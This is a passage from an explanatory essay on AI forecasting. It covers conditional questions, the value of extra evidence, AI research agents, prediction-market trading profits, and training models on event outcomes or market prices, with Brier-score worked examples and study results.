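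Platt scaling made these forecasts slightly worse, although it had been the AIA Forecaster's most valuable correction. GPT-5.1's forecasts may be less hedged than o3's. If so, developers will have to recheck such corrections for each new model.

Making forecasts consistent with each other may help AI systems reach the human level more than it helps them exceed it. In Metaculus's first contest, the Pros' forecasts on related questions were already nearly consistent, while the bots' were far from it. An AI system could still gain from checking many more relationships between questions than people have time for, but Yuan and colleagues say that cost and running time prevented them from applying their method to large sets of questions.

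### Conditional and causal questions

Most contest questions are about whether something will happen, but people making decisions more often want to know what will happen if they choose one option over another. A conditional question is about the chance of one event if another occurs, such as a stock market crash if the Democrats win the next election. The AIA Forecaster's tests did not include such questions.

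Alexander reported in November 2026 that the Forecasting Research Institute had tested AI systems on conditional questions in about late 2025, and that they did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. The systems seemed not to fully understand what a conditional was. Experts who spoke to Alexander expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters, but would not guess whether it was better or worse than an average smart person. FutureSearch, Preseen and Mantic already offer conditional forecasts to customers. The Institute expects better measurements within a few months.

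Progress on these questions is slow to measure because organisers can score a conditional forecast only if the condition comes true. If each condition has a 10% chance of coming true, they need about 1,000 questions to get 100 scores. Prediction markets have a related problem because they must refund traders whenever a condition fails.

A correct conditional forecast can mislead someone who wants to know about causes. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the economy will be bad before an election. The Democrats win 80% of the time if it is bad and 40% of the time if it is good. Whoever wins, a bad economy then stays bad 60% of the time and a good one turns bad 20% of the time. The economy is therefore bad after 43% of Democratic wins and 27% of Republican wins, even though the winner has no effect on it.

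The false effect disappears if the forecaster treats good and bad starting economies separately, because in each case the chances are the same for both parties. Alexander describes an approach to causal forecasting that extends this to many background facts. Ten yes-or-no facts have 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a human team to forecast one by one, but an AI system could do it at a modest cost.

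This lets AI do something people can't, but it works only if the list includes every background fact that matters and the conditional forecasts are accurate. Conditional forecasts are where AI has been weakest. If a model misunderstands conditionals the same way each time, it will repeat the mistake in all 1,024 combinations, and averaging will not remove it. At least one company, according to Alexander, already tries something similar, but nobody has published a study of how well it works.

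## Gathering more evidence

Combining skills and forecasts mostly helps forecasters make better use of what at least one of them already knows. They can also learn something none of them knew, which lowers the irreducible error itself. If AI forecasters can find useful evidence that the best human teams miss, they could become more accurate than those teams, even if the teams reason perfectly.

### What one more fact is worth

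Suppose the evidence so far gives each of 100 questions a 50% chance of resolving yes. A forecaster who uses that evidence perfectly says 50% every time and has a Brier score of 0.25. Now suppose one more fact about each question, such as whether a minister has booked a flight to the peace talks, divides them into 50 with a 70% chance and 50 with a 30% chance. The best possible score in either group is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The extra fact improves the score by 0.04, which better reasoning about the old evidence could not have done.

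A second fact, equally informative and unrelated to the first, adds less. If both favor the same outcome, the chance becomes 84% or 16%, but if they conflict, it returns to 50%.

| Facts known | Possible forecasts | Best Brier score | Gain from the last fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.250 | |
| 1 | 70% or 30% | 0.210 | 0.040 |
| 2 | 84%, 50% or 16% | 0.181 | 0.029 |
| 3 | 93%, 70%, 30% or 7% | 0.157 | 0.024 |

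Reading more can make a forecast worse when the second fact only repeats the first, as when two newspapers report the same leak. A forecaster who counts the repeat as new evidence says 84% when the true chance is still 70%. That worsens the expected score from 0.21 to about 0.23, which cancels half of the improvement from the first fact.

### Research by AI agents

AI forecasters can read far more than people for the same money. When Alexander asked FutureSearch's system about halving the rate of colds, it started three subagents (separate model runs that each research part of the question) and read 16 websites within two minutes, according to Astral Codex Ten. The full run took five minutes, cost $8 and gathered 212 sources, including a 2025 trial in which germicidal ultraviolet light did not significantly reduce infections. A person could have found that trial too, but Alexander estimates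 that a team of superforecasters would take weeks and charge tens of thousands of dollars for such a question.

FutureSearch has also published a program that looks for mispriced markets on Kalshi. It starts from about 3,500 open events and keeps the most heavily traded ones that seem suitable. Six agents then research each question. One looks up the current situation, and the others cover base rates, the main factors, expert opinion, and the best arguments for "yes" and for "no". Three model runs each use this research to produce a probability, and the program takes the median. The 153 forecasts in its February 2026 run would have cost around $92, at about $0.60 a question.

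AI systems can also keep updating their forecasts as news arrives. *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) replayed the news from January to March 2026 to several AI agents one day at a time, adding 244,000 articles to an archive of about seven million. The agents answered 330 open-ended questions and could revise their answers at any time. GPT-5.5 did best and kept improving over about 3,700 steps, but the answer it rated most likely was right only about a quarter of the time. In 27% of the cases where its final answer was wrong, it had given that answer a probability of at least 50%. Some of the other agents rarely revised their forecasts, or revised them without becoming more accurate.

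Most leading models read dozens of languages, so forecasting a provincial election in Indonesia doesn't require a researcher who speaks Indonesian. This breadth probably matters most on questions that no human team has time to research. It matters less in a contest like Metaculus's, where the Pros have time to research each one.

### Evidence that nobody has used yet

Some of the missing evidence is public, but nobody has put it together. In an interview in The Transcript Desk's *AI Superforecasters Are Here*, FutureSearch's chief executive, Dan Schwarz, describes how his company worked out the sources of OpenAI's revenue in 2024. No single report contained the answer, so FutureSearch combined dozens of data points, leaks and rumours. Schwarz estimates that more than 80% of the work in forecasting is research and reasoning about the present.

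AI systems still miss a good deal of this evidence. Cao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts*, had a language model review an AI forecaster's stock predictions after the outcomes were known. The forecaster had included 74% of the important factors it could have found. News about a ceasefire with Iran drove a broad rise in share prices, but only about half of the forecasts took this news into account, even though the forecaster's search summaries often mentioned it. Other missed factors required combining several sources, for example to see that a whole industry's shares were moving together. The 74% is a rough figure, since a reviewer who knows the outcome can easily overrate the facts that pointed to it.

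Other evidence is private. FutureSearch's program skips markets on reality shows that have finished filming and on celebrities' personal plans, because insiders may already know the answer and web searches won't reveal it. Outsiders can sometimes infer private decisions from public traces. *Better Forecasts, Better Decisions* (Agarwal, 2026) says that Preseen's system uses satellite images, government purchasing records, diplomatic flights and enrolments at international schools, and that it detected unusual Russian flights in December 2025 before anyone had reported them. Agarwal led an investment in Preseen and gives no example of this data improving a forecast.

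The remaining evidence doesn't exist until someone takes a measurement, such as polling a district for the first time. An AI system could help decide which measurements to pay for. A poll that would move a 50% forecast to 70% or 30% would lower the expected Brier score by 0.04, while one that would move it to 55% or 45% would lower it by only 0.0025. But a human team could commission the same poll, so new measurements improve forecasting in general more than they give AI an advantage over humans.

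### Training a model to do its own research

Developers usually collect the evidence before they train a forecasting model, so the model never learns what to look for. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) instead let a model search during training and rewarded it for the accuracy of the resulting forecast.

The training set had 2,113 Polymarket questions and the test set had 265 later ones, all with known outcomes. Each forecast date was 7 to 90 days before the outcome, at a time when the market price was between 10% and 90%. The model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, could make three web searches per question, open pages and fetch financial data, but it could not see the market price. Filters were meant to remove anything published after the forecast date. The reward was one minus the squared error, so a forecast of 70% scored 0.91 if the event happened and 0.51 if it did not. Giving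 no forecast scored 0.55.

The table compares Brier scores on the test questions, including the 104 that the market had put between 30% and 70%.

| Forecaster | All 265 questions | 104 uncertain questions |
|---|---|---|
| Market price | 0.189 | 0.232 |
| Always 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Trained model | 0.254 | 0.274 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.256 | 0.281 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two Gemini models | 0.273 to 0.286 | 0.295 to 0.319 |

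Afifi and colleagues emphasise that their small trained model finished ahead of every frontier model they tested. But its lead over Opus 4.5 was only 0.002, which could easily be luck, and both did slightly worse than a forecaster who always says 50%. The small model's clearest advantage was its cost, about one cent per question compared with 24 cents for Opus 4.5.

During training, the average number of searches the model attempted per question fell from 3.8 to 2.25. Afifi and colleagues interpret this as the model becoming more disciplined about evidence. However, the model was allowed only three searches, so an average of 3.8 means that before training it often tried to search after reaching that limit. Part of the drop must come from fewer of these failed attempts.

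The model's calibration error fell by 31%, from 0.185 to 0.128. In another run with search switched off, it fell by 39%, from 0.170 to 0.103, so most of the improvement doesn't seem to depend on learning to search. To measure what learning to search adds, researchers could train a second copy of the model on the same questions with fixed evidence and compare the two.

A well-chosen search can still change a forecast substantially. One question was whether Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by 30 June 2026. After reading mostly about Trump's first term, the trained model put the chance at 8%. It then found an April article about current negotiations over a nuclear deal and raised its forecast to 75%. The full article suggested that the talks were going through intermediaries, but the question required Trump to attend in person, so the model lowered its final forecast to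 20%. Opus 4.5 forecast 35% after two of its three searches returned nothing. The market probability was 11%, and no such meeting took place.

### More searching or better searching

AI models forecast much better with some searching than with none. In *WorldReasoner* (2026), access to search raised their accuracy from 58.7% to 68.8%. Accuracy reached 74.7% when they forecast shortly before the outcome, since more evidence existed by then.

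Beyond a basic amount, extra material seems to add little. *Hindcast* (2026) reports that access to an archive of past online discussions improved the Brier scores of eight out of nine models. But in a closer study of one model, accuracy was 61.0% with a quarter of the archive and 63.4% with all of it. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) compares a fixed archive with filtered web search. All eight models scored higher with web search, but by less than one Brier Index point on average, and 209 of the 233 questions showed no consistent difference.

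The same pattern appears when AI models forecast the course of AI training runs. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, gave models the first fifth of a training run and asked them to predict the rest. Giving the models records of related runs cut their error on smooth curves by 39%, while letting them run code and search the literature added little. The records helped because they showed how similar cases had turned out.

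Choosing what to search for can improve a forecast more than searching more. Cao and colleagues built a forecaster that first chooses a statistical model for the question, then looks up the numbers the model needs. To forecast whether a share will end the month above $200, it would look up the current price and how much the price usually moves. In a test on 37 events, this method used 11.7 searches per question and had a Brier score of 0.0802. When the system searched freely before choosing a model, it used 23.9 searches and had a worse score of 0.0882. The sample is very small, and these scores are for the initial estimate, before adjustments for recent news. But on a separate set of 142 questions, the complete system also beat three "deep research" agents that made many more searches.

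The choice of search service can matter more than the choice of model. *ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026) sent queries about 150 open market questions to four commercial search services every two days and saved the results. After the outcomes were known, it gave different AI models the same saved evidence. Switching the search service changed a model's Brier score by up to 0.043, which is about as much as the extra fact did in the 70/30 example and more than the difference between the best and worst models. When the models did much worse than the market, missed public information explained nearly three times as much of the gap as misreading the evidence did.

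Saving the search results in advance also kept out later evidence. When Tao and colleagues repeated the searches after the outcomes were known, the results all but revealed the answer for up to 92% of the questions, even with date filters on. Studies that search afterwards, including that of Afifi and colleagues, depend on how well they filter out such leaks.

More searching helps when the answer is already written down. In *SciExplore* (2026), a test of finding and combining information in scientific literature, the systems that searched most were the most accurate. A forecaster cannot look up the outcome and eventually has to work out what the evidence implies.

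*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) gives an example in which an AI forecaster had to predict whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. In one run, the forecaster reached 65% after finding Trump's order to rename the Gulf of Mexico, and stayed there through several inconclusive searches. It dropped to 28% at the end, when it connected its earlier findings that the page appeared to be an old one without automatic updates and that the site's maps were fixed images someone would have to redraw. The forecaster did not make this connection in four other runs. The average forecast was 57%, and the name did not appear in time.

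Better searching may get AI systems up to the human level without taking them past it. All the models that Tao and colleagues tested did worse than the market, so the market price probably already reflected much of the public information that the models missed. To beat the best human forecasters by research alone, an AI system has to find information that those forecasters have missed.

Cao and colleagues found some evidence that prediction markets leave errors uncorrected. With GPT-5.4, their system scored 0.1225 on live Polymarket questions, compared with 0.1494 for the market price at the time of the forecast (lower is better). Its lead was largest on cryptocurrency and share prices and almost zero on sport. For share prices, a textbook formula applied to public data also beat the market. This counts against the idea that traders in those markets already use all the available information,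 but it doesn't show that superforecasters miss as much about elections and wars.

### Trading profits as evidence

The most dramatic claim of superhuman forecasting is that $35 became $2 million on Kalshi. Agarwal puts the total at roughly $1.9 million and says Theo Summer made it in seven months, before co-founding Preseen. Neither Agarwal nor Astral Codex Ten describes the individual trades, so it isn't clear how much of the money came from better probabilities.

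A small advantage can earn a fortune if a trader uses it often enough. Suppose a market prices events at 50% when their true chance is 55%. If a trader stakes a tenth of their money on each event, their money typically grows by about 0.5% per bet. At about ten bets a day, $35 becomes roughly $2 million after seven months, or 2,200 bets. A trader who makes one such bet a week has about $41 after the same period. Both traders are equally accurate, and their Brier scores on these questions are only 0.0025 better than the market's. The example ignores fees and assumes that each bet pays out before the next and can be as large as the trader wants.

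Speed and breadth could explain much of the profit. According to Astral Codex Ten, a person may need several hours to find a mispriced market and several more to analyse it, while an AI system can bet on hundreds of markets a week.

Many profitable strategies need no forecasting advantage at all. Schwarz says that AI systems making money on Polymarket mostly use three of them:

- **Market-making:** the trader offers to buy a contract at 48 cents and sell it at 52, and earns four cents whenever both offers find a taker.
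- **Arbitrage:** if "yes" costs 40 cents on one site and "no" costs 55 cents on another, buying both costs 95 cents and pays a dollar whatever happens.
- **Trading on news:** the trader buys within seconds of an announcement, before other people have read it.

A trader's profits also depend on the skill of the other traders. More than 70% of Kalshi traders lost money over six months, according to The Business Index's *A Handful of Gen Z Traders Are Winning Big on Kalshi* (2026). A trader can profit by finding people who bet carelessly, without being better than a superforecaster. Reports of profitable bots are also subject to a selection effect, because people whose bots lost money have less reason to talk about it at conferences.

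In the second quarter of 2026, Preseen's bot won Market Pulse, a Metaculus tournament about finance, finishing ahead of all the human entrants. This is better evidence of accuracy, because the results depend on the forecasts and not on how many bets someone can place. But it was only one tournament in one field. Even Agarwal, who has a financial interest in Preseen's success, wrote in July that people still had a head-to-head edge over AI.

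FutureSearch's own trading is closer to a test of forecasting than market-making is. Once a week, the company picks heavily traded markets, mostly about geopolitics, and bets where its forecast differs most from the price. Schwarz says it has made hundreds of trades, but that its profits fluctuate too much to be strong evidence of forecasting skill.

### Why an edge runs out

A trader's own purchases reduce the profit available on further ones, because the cheapest offers sell first. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if an event happens costs about 40 cents, and an AI system correctly puts the chance at 50%. Other traders are offering 1,000 contracts at 41 cents, 1,000 at 44, 1,000 at 47 and 1,000 at 50. The expected profit is $90 on the first batch, $60 on the second, $30 on the third and nothing on the last. The system can therefore expect to make at most $180 from these offers, however much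 money it has.

Most markets are too small for very large bets. The median market on Kalshi and Polymarket that tracks a risk such as war has had $82,000 of trading in total, according to Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything*. A trader who bet a tenth of $2 million would be staking $200,000, more than twice that total. The founder told Alexander that he could not multiply his money by as much again, because his AI had already made most of the easy money on Kalshi and other people with similar systems were competing for the rest.

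Profits can therefore shrink while AI forecasts keep improving. When AI systems trade on what they find, they also move prices closer to the true probabilities, which makes the market a harder benchmark to beat. An AI forecaster could then appear stuck at the market's level because prices already reflect the evidence that AI systems gathered.

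## Training on how events turned out

In outcome training, developers have a forecasting model answer questions whose outcomes they already know, then adjust the model itself towards the forecasts that proved more accurate. Suppose top human forecasters give a type of event a 60% chance when the evidence supports 75%. A model that learned to imitate them would also give 60%. Outcome training would reward it for moving to 75%, even if nobody could explain why that was right. Because the reward depends on what happened rather than on human judgement, nothing in the method requires progress to stop at the human level. The method is difficult in practice because outcomes provide very little information about which forecasts were good, and developers have a limited number of them.

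### The training loop

The researchers behind *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, who include Tetlock, trained gpt-oss-120b, an open model with about 120 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour). They repeated five steps:

1. They choose a question and a cutoff date. One question was whether the Trump administration would announce an end to its 50% tariffs on Indian imports, or suspend them, before 1 March 2026. The cutoff was 15 January.
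2. They give the model news published up to the cutoff.
3. The model answers eight times. Its output is partly random, so the reasoning and the probability vary.
4. A program scores each forecast against the outcome, for example with the Brier score, where a smaller error earns a higher reward.
5. The program compares each reward with the average of the eight. It then adjusts the parameters so that the reasoning behind above-average forecasts becomes more likely and the rest less likely.

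This training scores the model's forecasts against how events turned out, and nobody judges its reasoning. When the reward was based on the Brier score, where lower is better, the model's score on 965 new questions fell from 0.186 to 0.165. Forecasting 28.5% for every question, the share that resolved "yes", would have scored 0.204.

Some of this improvement was better calibration, which top human forecasters already have. When comparing an event that happened with one that did not, the model gave the higher probability to the event that happened about 72.5% of the time before training and only 75.1% after. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026) warns that training can get credit for fixing a distortion that a simple calibration formula would also have fixed.

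The loop can also reinforce only what the model already does sometimes. If none of the eight attempts considers the decisive fact, the program has no good example to reinforce.

### Why one outcome teaches so little

Suppose the evidence supports a 70% chance, and the model's four attempts give 50%, 60%, 70% and 90%. The table shows how far each forecast's reward is above or below the group's average.

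| Forecast | If the event happens | If it does not | Average over many such questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.12 | +0.23 | −0.018 |
| 60% | −0.03 | +0.12 | +0.013 |
| 70% | +0.04 | −0.01 | +0.023 |
| 90% | +0.12 | −0.33 | −0.018 |

Suppose a model in training gives forecasts of 50%, 70% and 90% for an event whose true probability is 70%. If the event happens, the 90% forecast earns the largest reward, and if it doesn't, the 50% forecast does. The correct forecast of 70% earns the most only on average, over many such questions.

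It takes many questions for that average to show. If the true chance is q and one forecaster is always off by D, the expected lead of a perfect forecaster reaches two standard errors after about

**n = 16q(1 − q)/D²**

questions. This is the general form of the 4/D² rule for coin flips. Telling 70% from 90% takes about 84 questions, and telling 70% from 75% takes about 1,340. A training program doesn't run significance tests, but it has to learn through the same noise. Halving the remaining error therefore takes roughly four times as many outcomes, so progress from outcome training should slow down as a model gets close to the best possible forecasts, wherever the human level happens to be.

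A chess program can simply play more games, but each real event happens only once.

In the University of Oxford thesis *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, Levy (2025) measured the harm from noisy rewards using school maths problems with answers between 25 and 75. One copy of a small model was rewarded for getting close to the right answer. For another copy, Levy treated the answer as a probability and randomly replaced it with 0 or 100, so an answer of 70 had a 70% chance of becoming 100. After 512 problems, the copy trained with true answers was right about 75% of the time, and the copy trained with randomized answers about 65%. A third copy, rewarded only for formatting its answer correctly, was right about 67.5% of the time, slightly more often than the copy trained with randomized answers.

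But 512 problems is a small number, and models do learn something from outcomes when there are more of them. In *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025), two 14-billion-parameter models forecast better after training on real outcomes than copies trained on randomised ones.

GRPO, a training method common for maths and programming, adds a bias to the noise. It divides each adjustment by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which in the example above is 0.09 if the event happens and 0.21 if it does not. This shrinks the penalty for overconfidence relative to the reward, so the 90% forecast now gets the largest boost on average. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) derive a formula in *AlphaBet* for the forecast that such training favours. In this example it gives about 85%, when the right answer is 70%.

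*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect on real questions. With the division, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, compared with 7.9% without it. Most later forecasting studies leave the division out.

### Finding enough questions

As in tests on past events, the questions must concern events after the end of the model's original training data. Developers must also know the outcomes when they train the model on these questions. If the original data end a year before this training, no question with a horizon of more than a year qualifies, so the model gets no direct practice at long-range forecasting. Each new model also makes many old questions useless.

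Developers can't make up for the shortage by repeating questions either. Turtel and colleagues trained their model on each question only once, because on a second pass it starts to memorise the outcomes. They had 10,000 questions from Polymarket and added 100,000 generated by a program.

News articles can supply many more training questions. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, started with about 248,000 articles and had a language model write three questions from each. Another model checked that the article settled each question, picked the best question from each article and removed hints to the answer. This left 52,183 of the 745,000 questions. A model's forecasts kept improving as the researchers trained it on more of these questions.

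The training questions ask for a name or a place instead of a yes or no, which makes the reward less noisy. A model that reasons poorly will often get a yes-or-no question right by luck, but it will rarely guess, for example, the name of Ukraine's next prime minister.

Questions written from news articles can reveal part of the answer, because an article usually exists only if something happened. For example, asking who parliament will confirm as prime minister by 17 July 2025 suggests that it will confirm someone. A real forecaster would also have to consider that the vote might fail or be late. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* avoids this by using questions written only from what was known at the cutoff.

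Ye and colleagues trained their model to forecast each event on several dates, using only the news available on each date. This turned 1,028 Polymarket events into 3,965 training tasks. Compared with training on one date per event, it lowered the Brier score from 0.668 to 0.626. This version of the score adds up the squared errors for every possible answer. The benefit was greatest for forecasts made more than two weeks ahead. However, forecasts of the same event share its outcome, so the additional tasks gave the researchers far less than four times as much evidence.

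Live events provide a steady supply of new training questions. In *FutureWorld*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave three small models 500 new questions every evening for eight days, saved their searches and forecasts, and calculated the rewards the next evening. The researchers discarded the questions whose answers they couldn't retrieve by then, about 36% of the total, which would leave roughly 2,600 for the whole run.

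Training only on questions that resolve within a day gives the model fast feedback, but it limits the model to questions like whether tomorrow's high in Dallas will be 84 or 85°F. Practice on those may do little to improve its forecasts of a war six months ahead.

### Leaked answers

Live training also rules out leaked outcomes. With past events, leaks can spoil both the training and the test.

When a training question leaks its answer, the model is rewarded for spotting the answer instead of forecasting. Chandak and colleagues found that more than 40% of the questions their program had selected contained the answer. Training on 30,000 unfiltered questions made the model worse at forecasting. Training on 30,000 questions with only the leaks removed made it better, and 10,000 fully filtered questions improved it more.

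Other leaks come from how researchers choose the questions. Suppose 100 questions ask whether something will happen by the end of the year, and a researcher collects the resolved ones in June. If 20 of the events have already happened, those questions have resolved "yes" and the other 80 are still open. The researcher's set contains only "yes" answers, so a model that always predicts 100% gets a perfect score. Turtel and colleagues avoided this by testing only on questions that were originally due to close before they built the set.

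A model can also learn about the test period from its training questions. If it trains on the outcome of an autumn election, it may do better on a test question about the previous summer's polls. Turtel and colleagues therefore tested on forecasts dated after the last training outcome, and Ye and colleagues tested on later months than they trained on.

The test in Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, from March 2026, lacks this protection. Mantic trained gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 questions from August 2024 to December 2025 and tested it on a Metaculus contest from the second quarter of 2025. The test questions were new to the model, but some of the outcomes it trained on came after the contest and may have given it information that no forecaster had at the time.

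### Trained models against people and markets

Mantic's model is still one of the best published examples of training on how events turned out. The training raised its score from 38.6 to 45.8, on a scale where always forecasting 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. That put it slightly ahead of Gemini 3 Pro, the best general model in the test, but more training did not raise the score further.

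This plateau isn't good evidence of a limit on AI forecasting. Mantic had collected the evidence for each question before training began, so the model could not look for anything Mantic had missed. The evidence mattered, because a version trained without Mantic's research and tools gained 3 points instead of 7.

Training also made the model's forecasts less like those of other AI systems. The best combination of five forecasts used two from the trained model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. If AI models share blind spots learned from human writing, training on outcomes may remove some of them.

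| Study | Model size (parameters) | Training set | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues | 14 billion | 110,000 questions | Brier score fell from 0.215 to 0.190; OpenAI's o1 scored 0.202 and Polymarket 0.151 |
| Chandak and colleagues | 8 billion | about 54,000 questions | better Brier score than gpt-oss-120b on 302 new questions |
| Thinking Machines | 120 billion | about 10,000 questions | slightly ahead of Gemini 3 Pro |
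| Han and colleagues | 3 to 8 billion | 500 questions a day for 8 days | sometimes ahead of GPT-5.4 with web search |
| Ye and colleagues | 106 billion | 1,028 events, several dates each | Brier score (summed over answers) fell from 0.731 to 0.626; Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.624 |

None of these studies shows a trained model beating top human forecasters or market prices on new questions. Most compare the model only with other AI models, and those that include market prices found it well behind. In Ye and colleagues' test, the crowd typically gave the actual outcome about 1.5 times the probability their model gave it. The model that Afifi and colleagues trained to do its own searches also did worse than the market.

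Lightning Rod Labs, which employs several of Turtel's co-authors, reports that its outcome-trained Foresight-v3 ranked first among AI models on Prophet Arena, a University of Chicago forecasting test, in March 2026. Mantic's best tournament result came in the fall 2025 Metaculus Cup, where its system beat most of the professionals and the combined forecast of Metaculus users. That system used general models with no forecasting training.

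Companies could be getting better results than they publish. ForecastBench allows extra training, so the systems that tied with superforecasters in July may have had it.

One hint that a trained model had information missing from market prices comes from a simulation by Turtel and colleagues. Their model bet on one share in each of 1,265 Polymarket questions and made $52 after allowing a cent per trade for costs. A forecaster can be less accurate than the market overall and still profit if it tends to bet on the side the market underprices. But o1 made $39 without this training, and a simple bias in the prices could have helped both models. The simulation also used past questions, so an undetected leak of the outcomes could have contributed.

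To find out what their model had learned, Ye and colleagues gave several other models the articles it had found before training and those it found after. The articles found after training improved those models' Brier scores by 0.011 to 0.016. When the trained and untrained models read identical articles, the trained model's Brier score was better by about 0.06. The model had therefore improved about four times as much at turning evidence into probabilities as at finding evidence.

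Better use of evidence could take a model past the best humans only if they also misuse their evidence to some extent.

### Training on market prices

Levy proposes avoiding the noise by rewarding the model for matching the market price instead of the outcome. If the price is 70%, a 70% forecast gets the best reward. The developer also doesn't have to wait for the event, because a price is available as soon as people trade.

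Levy trained models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on the 512 most heavily traded Polymarket questions, with a short news summary for each question. All three ended up closer to the market than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model. They stopped improving at about the same point, which Levy attributes to the limited information in the summaries.

The experiment can't show that the models forecast well, because the test also measured closeness to the market price. A model more accurate than the market would have lost points whenever it disagreed with the price. Levy's comparison with outcome training is also weak. The outcome-trained models ended up forecasting 50% for every question, but Levy had used the division by the standard deviation, and added a note in October 2026 that this weakened those results.

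Training a model on market prices doesn't always limit it to the crowd's accuracy. A model trained to minimize its squared distance from the market price does best by forecasting the average price of all questions that look the same given its evidence. If the market is right on average across those questions, this equals the share that resolve "yes", even if individual prices are wrong. A model rewarded on outcomes does best by forecasting that same share, so both kinds of training have the same target.

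Suppose many questions look alike to the model, and 70% of them resolve "yes".

| Market prices | Forecast the model learns | Market's Brier score | Model's Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% or 80%, at random | 70% | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Always 60% | 60% | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 60% or 80%, because traders can tell which events are likelier | 70% | 0.20 | 0.21 |

When the market's errors are random, they cancel out in training and the model becomes more accurate than the prices it learned from. When the market has a consistent bias, the model learns it, and more training on prices won't remove it. The model also remains less accurate than the traders when they have information it lacks.

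Price training also penalizes the model for using evidence that traders have overlooked. Suppose diplomatic flights divide those questions into two groups, with chances of 80% and 60%, but traders ignore the flights and price everything at 70%. A model trained on prices learns to ignore the flights too, whereas one trained on outcomes can learn to use them.

Whether outcomes or market prices are the better training target depends on how many similar questions the developer has. For events with a 70% chance, the variance of the outcome is 0.21, while prices that are randomly off by 10 percentage points have a variance of 0.01. After n similar questions, the average outcome has an expected squared error of 0.21/n, and the average price has 0.01/n plus the square of the market's bias. If the bias is five percentage points, outcomes become the better target after 80 similar questions. If it is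 one point, that takes 2,000. Prices are most useful where the market has little bias or similar past events are scarce.

Training on a later market price can teach a model more than the crowd knows today. *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models* (2026) describes a model that forecasts company mergers. Its training target combines the eventual outcome with the probability implied by the market seven days after the forecast. The market probability makes up 30% of the target when the companies announce the deal, and its share falls to zero as the deal nears its conclusion.

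If the model's forecast reflects information that traders will learn within the week, the later price moves towards that forecast, and training rewards the model for being early. A market bias that lasts longer than a week would still affect that price, but the target also includes the outcome, which reduces the bias the model learns. Developers could reduce it further by using an even later price, up to the price at resolution, which equals the outcome, but the target would be noisier and they would have to wait longer for it.
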